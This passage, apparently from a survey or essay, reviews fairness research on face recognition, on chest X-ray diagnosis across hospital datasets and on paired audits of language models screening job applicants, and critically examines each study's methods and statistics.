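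The fairness tests used two datasets. The first was AgeDB again, this time with age as the sensitive attribute. The gap was the largest difference in accuracy between any two of four age groups. SMAC_301 had a gap of 18.8 points, compared with 21.1 to 28.9 for the standard models trained on VGGFace2. The searched networks from CelebA also did better than their rivals, though SMAC_010 did so by less than a point. These gaps are large for any model, and they are hard to compare because guessing gives 50% accuracy on such tests and ReXNet's overall accuracy was only 59.2%.

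For the second dataset, RFW, with race as the attribute, Dooley and colleagues report verdicts instead of numbers. They tested the networks from both training collections on five fairness measures, for ten comparisons. The searched networks beat every standard model on both accuracy and fairness in five of these, and were among the best trade-offs between the two in the other five. A very accurate model can meet that second standard easily, because the most accurate model is always among the best trade-offs, however large its fairness gap.

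Several of the datasets also share sources. The six accuracy tests draw on only three collections of people. CFP_FF and CFP_FP both come from one collection of celebrities. CFP_FF pairs frontal views with each other, and CFP_FP pairs frontal views with profiles. CALFW and CPLFW re-pair people from LFW to make the test harder in age or pose. RFW takes its faces from MS-Celeb-1M, another celebrity collection, and MS1MV2 is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

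All of these photographs come from the web, and most show famous people. The same actors and politicians can appear in several collections, so a network trained on VGGFace2 may already have seen some of the people in its test set. Even collections with no people in common share professional lighting and make-up, and perhaps a tendency to show younger women and older men, as in the training sets of Albiero and colleagues. If these shared features cause the gap, it will appear in every celebrity dataset and look like a property of the network.

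MORPH and the Notre Dame photographs come from a different kind of source than the celebrity images, and Albiero and colleagues found very different gaps on them. None of the searched networks has results on such a collection. A model that is fair on one population is often less fair on another, as happens when X-ray models are moved between hospitals, and agreement among celebrity datasets gives little reason to expect the networks' fairness to carry over to these photographs. Dooley and colleagues accept that they studied few datasets and that their results may not generalise.

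### Transformers against convolutional networks

Other researchers have asked whether one class of architectures is fairer than another. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, so they represent it through local patterns such as edges and skin texture. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other from the first layer. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which type is more biased.

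Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, found more gender bias in transformers than in convolutional networks. They took four networks of each kind and trained two versions of each further on photographs of chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers. One version's training set had equal numbers of women and men in every job. In the other's, 90% of the executives and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They then tested both versions on the same balanced set of photographs and measured bias as the difference between their accuracies. The difference averaged 0.11 for the convolutional networks and 0.17 for the transformers, or 54% more.

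This measures how much skewed training data harms a network, not how differently the network treats women and men. The two families also overlap. The convolutional network ResNet152 scored 0.18, worse than two of the four transformers.

The transformers had apparently learned the task badly. Mandal and colleagues also give each difference as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training. Dividing the difference by that percentage gives an accuracy between 40% and 50% for the transformers and between 54% and 75% for the convolutional networks, on a task where guessing gives 25%. The researchers also retrained every layer of the transformers but only the final blocks of the convolutional networks. The earlier 54% figure may reflect how well the transformers were trained more than how they process images.

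A second measure compared how closely the networks associated each job with pictures of men and of women. Transformers had stronger associations in three of four conditions. In the fourth, with faces blacked out and balanced training data, the convolutional networks scored 80% higher, and Mandal and colleagues write that they are not sure why.

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*. Their networks classify whether a camera image shows a live face or a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask. The dataset contains African, East Asian and Central Asian people, and they excluded all the Central Asians from training. They report that a transformer, DeiT-S, reduced the gap between African and East Asian people by 83%.

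That reduction is relative to an older method based on skin texture, not to a convolutional network, and it sets a gap in error rates against a gap in accuracy. Their own convolutional network, ResNet18, did as well as DeiT-S on this comparison:

| | ResNet18, pretrained | DeiT-S, pretrained | ViT-Tiny, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of network | Convolutional | Transformer | Transformer |
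| Gap in average error, African and East Asian people (points) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Live Central Asian faces rejected as fakes | 10.44% | 2.89% | 2.04% |

The transformers' advantage is in the second row of results, which covers people missing from the training data. ResNet18 rejected one in ten of them. Leaving a group out is the most extreme imbalance a training set can have, so the data created this problem, and the choice of network determined how severe it was.

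ViT-Tiny kept the advantage on Central Asian faces, but its gap between the other two groups was seven times that of DeiT-S. Ntung and colleagues also found that restarting the training could lower its overall accuracy from 96.5% to 92%, so its figures in the table could be quite different in another run. They acknowledge that their study uses a single dataset.

*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven networks that recognise facial expressions, such as happiness or anger. It averaged four fairness measures over age, gender and race. The two general-purpose transformers had the highest bias scores, 19.0 for ViT and 16.7 for CLIP, while the three convolutional networks scored between 14.6 and 15.6. One of the four measures, treatment equality, compares ratios of error rates, so it is sensitive to small denominators. ViT has very high values on this measure. Without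 it, all seven networks score between 10.7 and 12.8, and the two transformers still have the highest scores, but CLIP's is now higher than ViT's.

This study had four datasets, and Hosseini and colleagues used them for an exercise that is rare in this literature. They trained a network on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn:

| Dataset left out | Accuracy on the three training datasets | Accuracy on the one left out |
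|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Fer2013 | 54.1% | 71.2% |
| ExpW | 59.0% | 44.0% |
| AffectNet | 57.0% | 45.9% |

Accuracy rose by 17 points in one case and fell by 15 in another. Hosseini and colleagues caution that some datasets may contain easier expressions. They also trained a network to recognise which dataset an image came from, and it mostly succeeded, so the datasets differ in ways a model can detect, such as lighting or resolution.

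The leave-one-out exercise covered only one convolutional network and measured only its overall accuracy. The bias scores come from a single test on all four datasets pooled together, so they don't show whether transformers are the more biased architecture on each dataset or whether one large dataset accounts for the pooled result. Repeating the leave-one-out exercise with all seven networks and recording the gaps between groups would have answered that.

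### Separating pretraining from architecture

Developers usually train these networks on a large general collection of images first, which is called pretraining, and then on a smaller dataset for the task. ImageNet, a set of labelled web photographs, is a common choice for pretraining. The network retains what it learns from these images, so any lack of dark-skinned faces among them can still affect it after the later training.

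Pretraining can therefore be a confounder, a factor that differs along with the architecture and could produce the gap by itself. If a study compares a convolutional network pretrained on one collection with a transformer pretrained on another, its result mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining. Ntung and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Both of their pretrained networks started from ImageNet, but with different training objectives, and ViT-Tiny differs from DeiT-S in size as well as in pretraining. Any of these differences could explain the 0.94.

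A crossed experiment separates the causes by training every architecture with every pretraining collection. Suppose that the gaps, in percentage points, come out like this:

| | Pretrained on collection 1 | Pretrained on collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 6 | 3 |
| Transformer | 5 | 2 |

A team that had only the first network with collection 1 and only the second with collection 2 would measure gaps of 6 and 2 and credit the transformer with an improvement of 4 points. The full table shows that the architecture accounts for 1 point and the pretraining data for 3. For a pretraining collection $p$, the effect of the architecture is

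$$D_p = G_{\text{transformer},\,p} - G_{\text{convolutional},\,p}$$

where $G$ is the gap. Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both −1. If the transformer's gap with collection 1 were 8 instead of 5, $D_1$ would be +2 and $D_2$ still −1. Asking which architecture is fairer would then have no general answer, because it would depend on the pretraining data.

Training from scratch is a poor substitute for the second collection. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they need more training examples, as ViT-Tiny's instability illustrates. A comparison without pretraining puts transformers at a disadvantage that has little to do with how they treat groups of people.

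The comparison should include more than one architecture of each kind, since the bias measure of Mandal and colleagues ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 among convolutional networks alone. The networks should be similar in size and tuned with equal effort. Three architectures of each of the two kinds, two pretraining collections, two task datasets and five random seeds make 120 runs, about a third of the number in the study by Dooley and colleagues. Pretraining would take the most compute because it has to be done separately for all twelve combinations of architecture and collection. At least one test set should contain people who aren't celebrities.

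## Chest X-ray diagnosis across six datasets

Hospitals and research institutes in several countries have published large collections of chest X-rays with the patients' diagnoses, ages and sexes. Researchers can therefore run the transfer check on patients from another city or country, whereas the face recognition studies mostly ran it on more celebrities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of models this way in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. A model's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on predicted its accuracy on other datasets, but the size of its gaps between patient groups often did not carry over.

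### 3,456 models from one Boston dataset

The six collections differ in size and in the share of X-rays with each diagnosis:

| Dataset | Place | Images | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
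| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

"No finding" means the X-ray looks healthy. Effusion is fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

Yang and colleagues trained on the Boston data and kept the other five datasets for testing. They trained 3,456 models with the same convolutional network, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four sensitive attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training algorithms, twelve settings and three random seeds.

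One of the six algorithms is plain training. ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to groups that are small or on which the model does badly. DANN is a form of adversarial debiasing in which the second network predicts the sensitive attribute from the main network's internal features rather than its outputs. CDANN does the same, but separately for patients with and without the diagnosis. The sixth algorithm averages the network's weights over training and does not take groups into account.

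Yang and colleagues measured gaps in underdiagnosis. For the three diseases, they compared false negative rates, the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. For "no finding", they compared false positive rates, because a false positive there is an ill patient whom the model declares healthy. The age gap is between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and the race gap is between Black and white patients.

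### Demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a correlation in the training data that helps a model predict but has no clinical basis. If enlarged hearts are more common among older patients in Boston, a network that can estimate age from an X-ray can gain accuracy by raising every older patient's score, whatever the heart looks like. It will then miss enlarged hearts more often in younger patients.

To test how well a network's features predict a patient's age, race or sex, Yang and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to those features. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random member of the target group than to a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The features contained a lot of demographic information for all four diagnoses. Models that encoded more of it also had larger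 gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

These correlations don't prove that the models used the information, since a network can encode a patient's age without relying on it for the diagnosis, as Yang and colleagues note. The training algorithm may also affect both encoding and the gaps. DANN is designed to reduce encoding and can shrink gaps too, so pooling its models with models trained the standard way could produce a correlation even if encoding were harmless.

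### Debiasing at home

With plain training, the gaps between age groups in Boston reached 30 points. For cardiomegaly, the false negative rates of the youngest and oldest groups differed by 20 points. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping overall AUROC about the same, and debiasing also worked for other diagnoses and attributes.

For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age), as expected from the theorem that Chen and colleagues recount. Unequal base rates explain some but not all of the original gaps. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test set so that every group had the same base rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

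### Half of the combinations gave little guidance

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on the other datasets. For each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, they correlated these results with the models' results on the Boston data. The correlation for AUROC was high in all 16. The correlation for the gap was negative in five, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98, so a hospital could have picked the fairest model from the Boston results alone. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Debiased models for income prediction also lost their parity when Ding and colleagues moved them between American states, but the pneumothorax result is worse because choosing a model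 by its Boston results could lead to larger gaps elsewhere.

Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race. Eight of the 16 combinations involve race, including the one with the correlation of −0.50, so these eight compare two American datasets and provide no evidence about Spain or Vietnam.

Sampling error also pulls correlations towards zero, which could explain some of the weak ones. The Boston test set has 5,027 images of Black women and 18,032 of white men. If 3.4% of each show a pneumothorax, the false negative rates come from about 170 and 610 images, and the gap between them has a standard error of roughly four percentage points. Sampling error is a poor explanation for the correlation of −0.50, which had a p-value of 0.004.

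### Where the new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues also split the gap on a new dataset into parts. Let $F$ be the false positive rate for women ($w$) or men ($m$), and let $G = F_w - F_m$ be the gap. Then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{home}} + (F_w^{\text{new}} - F_w^{\text{home}}) - (F_m^{\text{new}} - F_m^{\text{home}})$$

The new gap is the old gap plus the change for women minus the change for men. Their example is a plainly trained "no finding" model that went in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford its gap was −0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Boston the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so

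$$-0.1 + 3.9 - 0.8 = 3.0$$

The paper gives the Boston gap as 3.2 points, a difference that rounding can only just explain. The model classified 39 more of every 1,000 ill women as healthy in Boston than at Stanford, compared with 8 more of every 1,000 ill men.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model and shows where a change occurred but not why. One possible cause is the cutoff on the model's score. Yang and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, and healthy X-rays are four times as common in the Boston data as in the Stanford data. A more lenient cutoff in Boston would raise the false positive rate for both sexes, and more for women if a larger share of ill women than ill men had scores near the cutoff. Recalculating the gap with the Stanford cutoff would test this.

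A gap can also close because the model gets worse. If a model's false positive rate is three points higher for women than for men on its original dataset, and moving to a new dataset raises it by one point for women and four for men, the gap disappears even though both rates have risen. Looking at both groups' rates, as the formula requires, reveals this.

For the other diagnoses and attributes, a significant part of the gap on the new dataset also arose because moving the model affected the two groups unequally. Closing the gap on the original dataset does not remove this part. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical AI models on outside data.

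### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model using only the home data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice in 42 settings, each a combination of an outside dataset, a diagnosis and an attribute. They considered only models whose home AUROC was close to that of the best plainly trained model, and measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the fairest available model's.

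Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on the dataset it was trained on. Among the training algorithms compared, DANN did best.

The p-value for the first comparison was $9.6 \times 10^{-94}$, which overstates the evidence. With 42 settings, the rank test can't produce a p-value below about $10^{-24}$, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. In that case, the p-value corresponds to the recommended rule winning about 76% of comparisons between resampled averages. The 42 settings also overlap heavily. Sixteen use the Stanford data, including every setting that involves race. The rule is a reasonable guess, but this test doesn't establish it.

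Choosing a model by its encoding score might work because a shortcut depends on how age, sex or race relates to disease in the training data, and that relationship changes from place to place. For example, more than a fifth of the patients in the Hanoi dataset are under 18, while the Boston dataset has none. Moving between the two should affect a model that relies on the outline of the heart less than one that relies partly on the patient's age. Luck may also contribute, because the model with the smallest of many noisy gaps is often just the luckiest. The encoding score is less noisy because it uses every image.

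### The dispute over removing demographic information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing this information can create bias. If the features reveal nothing about age, the model must flag the same share of older and younger patients. This is demographic parity, which forces errors when the base rates differ, as they do on Adult. If $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the two groups' error rates and $b_0$ and $b_1$ their base rates,

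$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues compared this kind of removal with a weaker kind, which makes the features alike only among patients with the same outcome and so allows the base rates to differ. They tested both on tables of people and on two diagnoses from the Stanford dataset, after deleting half of the positive cases in one group to make the base rates more unequal. These are the equalized odds gaps:

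| Data | Plain training | All demographic information removed | Removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert, edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CheXpert, cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

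Full removal widened the gap on four of the five tabular datasets but roughly halved it on both X-ray tasks, so a team with only census data would give the opposite advice from a team with only X-rays. The methods still left some information about sex in the X-ray features. A separate classifier could predict the patient's sex from them with an AUROC of about 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from partial removal. Calibration also worsened, with the difference in calibration bias between the sexes rising from 0.01 to 0.10 for edema.

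They also prove that removal within each outcome still holds when base rates change, while full removal does not. This suggests that CDANN's fairness should carry over to new hospitals better than DANN's, but Yang and colleagues found the best results with DANN. The proof assumes that the images of ill and healthy patients in each group stay the same and only their proportions change. That is unlikely across hospitals with different scanners.

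Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, used the same Boston data and found no consistent link between how strongly a model encodes demographic information and how large its gaps between groups are. They trained small classifiers on different layers of RAD-DINO, a large network pretrained on chest X-rays. The early layers encoded race least (an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers) but produced some of the largest differences between groups.

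The choice of measure might explain this disagreement, though the dataset can't. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC between groups, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a cutoff. If a model adds a fixed amount to every older patient's score, the order of scores within each age group stays the same, so neither group's AUROC changes. But at the same cutoff, the model now misses relatively more disease in younger patients. Comparing AUROC between groups therefore can't detect the simplest kind of shortcut. Gupta and colleagues list their reliance on AUROC and on one dataset as limitations.

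Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured error rates on 15,000 patients from the Stanford dataset. They erased the age, sex and race information that a linear model could extract from a network's features, then trained classifiers on what remained. With BiomedCLIP, a general medical network, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 fell from 16.7 points to 5.4. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. The gap for patients over 80 changed sign with BiomedCLIP, from −2.7 to +3.5 points. These figures come from three random seeds, and the erasure experiment used only the Stanford dataset.

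Askari and Golnari also measured gaps without erasure on the NIH data, and found them different enough from the Stanford gaps that they declined to pool the two datasets. Part of the difference comes from the reference group. They always compared patients with the largest age group, which was 60 to 80 at Stanford and 40 to 60 in the NIH data. The gap between these two age groups is similar in both datasets. In the NIH data, the rate was 5.7 to 9.8 points lower for patients aged 60 to 80 than for those aged 40 to 60. At Stanford, it was 8.6 or 6.9 points lower, depending on the network.

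Other recent results are similar. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one model did better for men than for women, and worst for people under 40, on the Stanford, NIH and Spanish data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a model that underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients across five chest X-ray datasets, with larger gaps than radiologists had. The same groups can therefore do worse at many hospitals even when the ranking of models by gap size changes. A buyer can expect most models to miss more disease in young patients, but can't know which model will have the smallest gap.

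### MEDFAIR

An earlier benchmark found less benefit from debiasing, even on data from the same source as the training data. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained over 7,000 models to compare eleven algorithms, including plain training, on ten medical imaging datasets, from chest X-rays to brain scans. They argued that a claim such as "algorithm A works better than B for medical imaging" needs several datasets and a test of whether A wins consistently. They ranked the algorithms in each scenario and compared the average ranks. No algorithm was significantly better than plain training, either on data from the same source or on another dataset of the same kind.

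This doesn't show that debiasing has no effect. With $k$ algorithms and $N$ scenarios, the test they used calls two average ranks different only if they are at least

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ is about 3.2 for eleven algorithms. The ten datasets and their attributes make 20 scenarios, so an algorithm would have to beat plain training by about 3.4 places out of eleven on average. The transfer tests had only two pairs of datasets, so the required difference was larger still. The main rankings also use AUROC, which may hide the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues removed.

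The rule for choosing among trained models made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues chose among plainly trained models by how well they performed for the worst-off group, instead of overall, while requiring that no group be needlessly worse off. This significantly improved the worst-off group's AUROC without significantly reducing overall AUROC. As Yang and colleagues also found, the choice among trained models mattered at least as much as the training method.

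More recent studies on single datasets have mixed results. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on the NIH data and found no significant difference among them in how much AUROC varied between groups (p = 0.32). *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a new debiasing method and evaluates it only on the Stanford data. Given the Boston results, the method's ranking against six others may not hold at another hospital.

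### Holding the patients constant

When a model moves from Stanford to Boston, the patients, scanners and base rates all change together. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *FairDomain*, separated the images from the people. They collected two types of image of the retina, called en face and SLO, from the same patients at an American eye hospital. One of their tasks was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 10,000 patients. They trained on the en face images and tested on both types:

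| AUROC | En face images | SLO images |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.803 | 0.537 |
| White minus Black patients | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Non-Hispanic minus Hispanic patients | 0.079 | 0.038 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Tian and colleagues write that disparities generally got worse after the change, but for glaucoma these three gaps shrank because the model had nearly stopped working. Its AUROC of 0.537 is close to guessing, and guessing performs equally badly for every group. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) make the same point about debiasing methods in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. Replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses narrows its gaps, and replacing all of them removes the gaps but makes the model useless.

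On a second task, outlining a part of the optic nerve called the cup, the model kept more of its ability and some gaps did grow. Its overlap with the correct outline, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.888 to 0.700, while the gap between women and men rose from 0.003 to 0.018 and the largest gap between racial groups rose from 0.020 to 0.037. The patients were the same, so the new type of image was enough to alter the gaps. A hospital that replaces its scanners may therefore need to measure the gaps again, even if its patients stay the same.

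## Language models screening job applicants

Researchers can test directly whether a sign of race or sex changes a language model's decision by giving the model the same résumé under two names and comparing its answers. This is harder with chest X-rays. A network can estimate a patient's age from the image, but researchers can't change the age while leaving the rest of the image as it was.

Some audits of this kind found that language models favour white applicants, others found that they favour Black applicants, and a recent one found no reliable difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

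### What a paired test proves

Economists first used paired tests on human employers, answering job advertisements with invented applications that were identical except for a name typical of one group. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, describe one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employers' response rate by 2.1 percentage points.

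For a language model, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i, a) - f(x_i, b)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a résumé, $a$ and $b$ are names typical of two groups, and $f$ is the model's score, or 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Each applicant's skills and experience appear in both terms and cancel out. With yes-or-no answers, only the pairs that get different answers count. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them it advanced only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name, so the gap is $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.12 points. In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference.

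The gaps on Adult, COMPAS and the X-rays are between different people, so the model is only one possible cause. A paired test gives both groups the same qualifications, and it uses no recorded outcomes, so label bias can't distort it. It therefore shows that the name caused the difference in the model's answers.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-3.5 for bias in two ways, using applications from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had the model rate each application from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The researchers couldn't tell whether any of this was bias, because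 the groups might have differed in their qualifications. They then wrote eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and compared the ratings.

A test for racial bias has to compare exactly matched applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instructions in a hiring test and seemed to find a drop of 0.32 for Black names, but the drop was 0.01 once they compared matched applications. The Black names in that part of the test had been assigned to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others.

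A paired test does not measure whether the model's judgments are good, and it covers only the signals that the researchers change. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the groups' relative pass rates hardly changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and sex from the remaining text. A model can therefore ignore names and still disadvantage a group through other parts of the text.

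### Four studies with different winners

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, and an employer can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 advertisements from nine occupations. Each résumé appeared under 80 names, all with the surname Williams, with 20 names for each combination of race (Black or white) and sex. For each advertisement, they selected the closest tenth of the résumés and tested whether the groups appeared equally often among them.

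White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests, but 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which isn't a whole number. The shares match 69 and 7 out of 81, so the race result probably pools several cutoffs. The shares also don't show how large the differences were.

In Wilson and Caliskan's study, men's names did better than women's in 14 of the 27 tests and worse in 3. This result is shaky because it is hard to reconcile with the comparisons within each race, where women's names did better among both white names (7 tests to 5) and Black names (18 to 4). The clearest result was that Black men's names did worse than white men's names in all 27 tests.

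Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite for race when they gave their eight versions of each application to eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. The differences were small, plotted on an axis that runs only from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held under four rewordings of the prompt, an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and a switch to a mostly white school district in West Virginia.

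An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They did not use pairs. They drew each applicant's work history, education, skills and name at random, so with this many résumés the groups' qualifications should be the same on average. These are the differences in points from the average white man, after controls:

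| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White names | +0.223 | 0 |

Among women, Black names scored 0.156 points higher than white names. Among men, they scored 0.303 points lower. The average of the two is −0.074, the overall race gap that An and colleagues report. Testing only women's names would have shown a bias in favour of Black applicants, and testing only men's names would have shown a bias against them.

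The differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who is hired near a cutoff. If an employer hired everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would be hired. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than comparable white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The same researchers published a version with five models in 2025. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

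### Realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested chat models by asking whether to interview applicants, using about 110 information technology résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averages over the four. With a plain prompt, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

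The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details produced a gap of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black applicants in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Mistral Small 24B, a smaller open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps between women and men were generally smaller and always favoured women.

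The gaps remained after the researchers removed phrases praising diversity, a likely cause, from Meta's description. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signalled group changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

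Karvonen and Marks also tried a debiasing method that changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. They ran the open models on artificial texts about people of different groups and averaged the models' internal activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction $u$ that encodes race or sex. During screening, they moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

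$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in every setting tested. The directions came from the artificial texts and still worked on résumés, so the method passed a demanding transfer check. The loss in general ability varied by model. On a broad knowledge test, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and the smallest Gemma model's fell by 3.7.

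### Audits from 2026

Gao and colleagues had 14 models screen the same invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level job postings, using one fixed prompt. Because only the model changed, differences between the results come from the models. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names. The 13 later models had either no significant race gap or one in favour of Black names, at most 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). None of the later models significantly favoured men, and Claude 3 Haiku advanced women 5.8 points more often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in their older generation.

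Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models that were current in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, varied the name among 40 options, and asked the models for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, profiles with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, so a small advantage may well exist. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did.

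Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. The researchers therefore combined each kind of name, title and pronoun with each kind of wording in 300 résumés. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, three of four models gave the male name a higher salary when the wording was the same, by $911 to $1,208, while GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect. In the role of a senior expert, only one model did. The male wording raised the estimates of all four models in both roles.

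### Lining the studies up

| Study | Models | Résumés | Signal | Job | Prompt | Outcome | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554, public collection | First name | 9 occupations | 10 search instructions, averaged | Place in the closest tenth | White people, men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models | 801 real applications with interviews | Name, pronouns, title | Teacher | Job description, written summary first | Rating, 1–5 | Women, minorities |
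| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | About 361,000, invented | Name | 20 entry-level jobs | Short, job title only | Score, 0–100 | Women; white men over Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open chat models | About 110 | Name | Information technology | Company details, instructions against bias | Interview, yes or no | Black people, women |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models | Invented | Name | 6,006 entry-level postings | One fixed prompt | Callback, yes or no | White people and men (GPT-3.5); Black people, women or nobody (the rest) |
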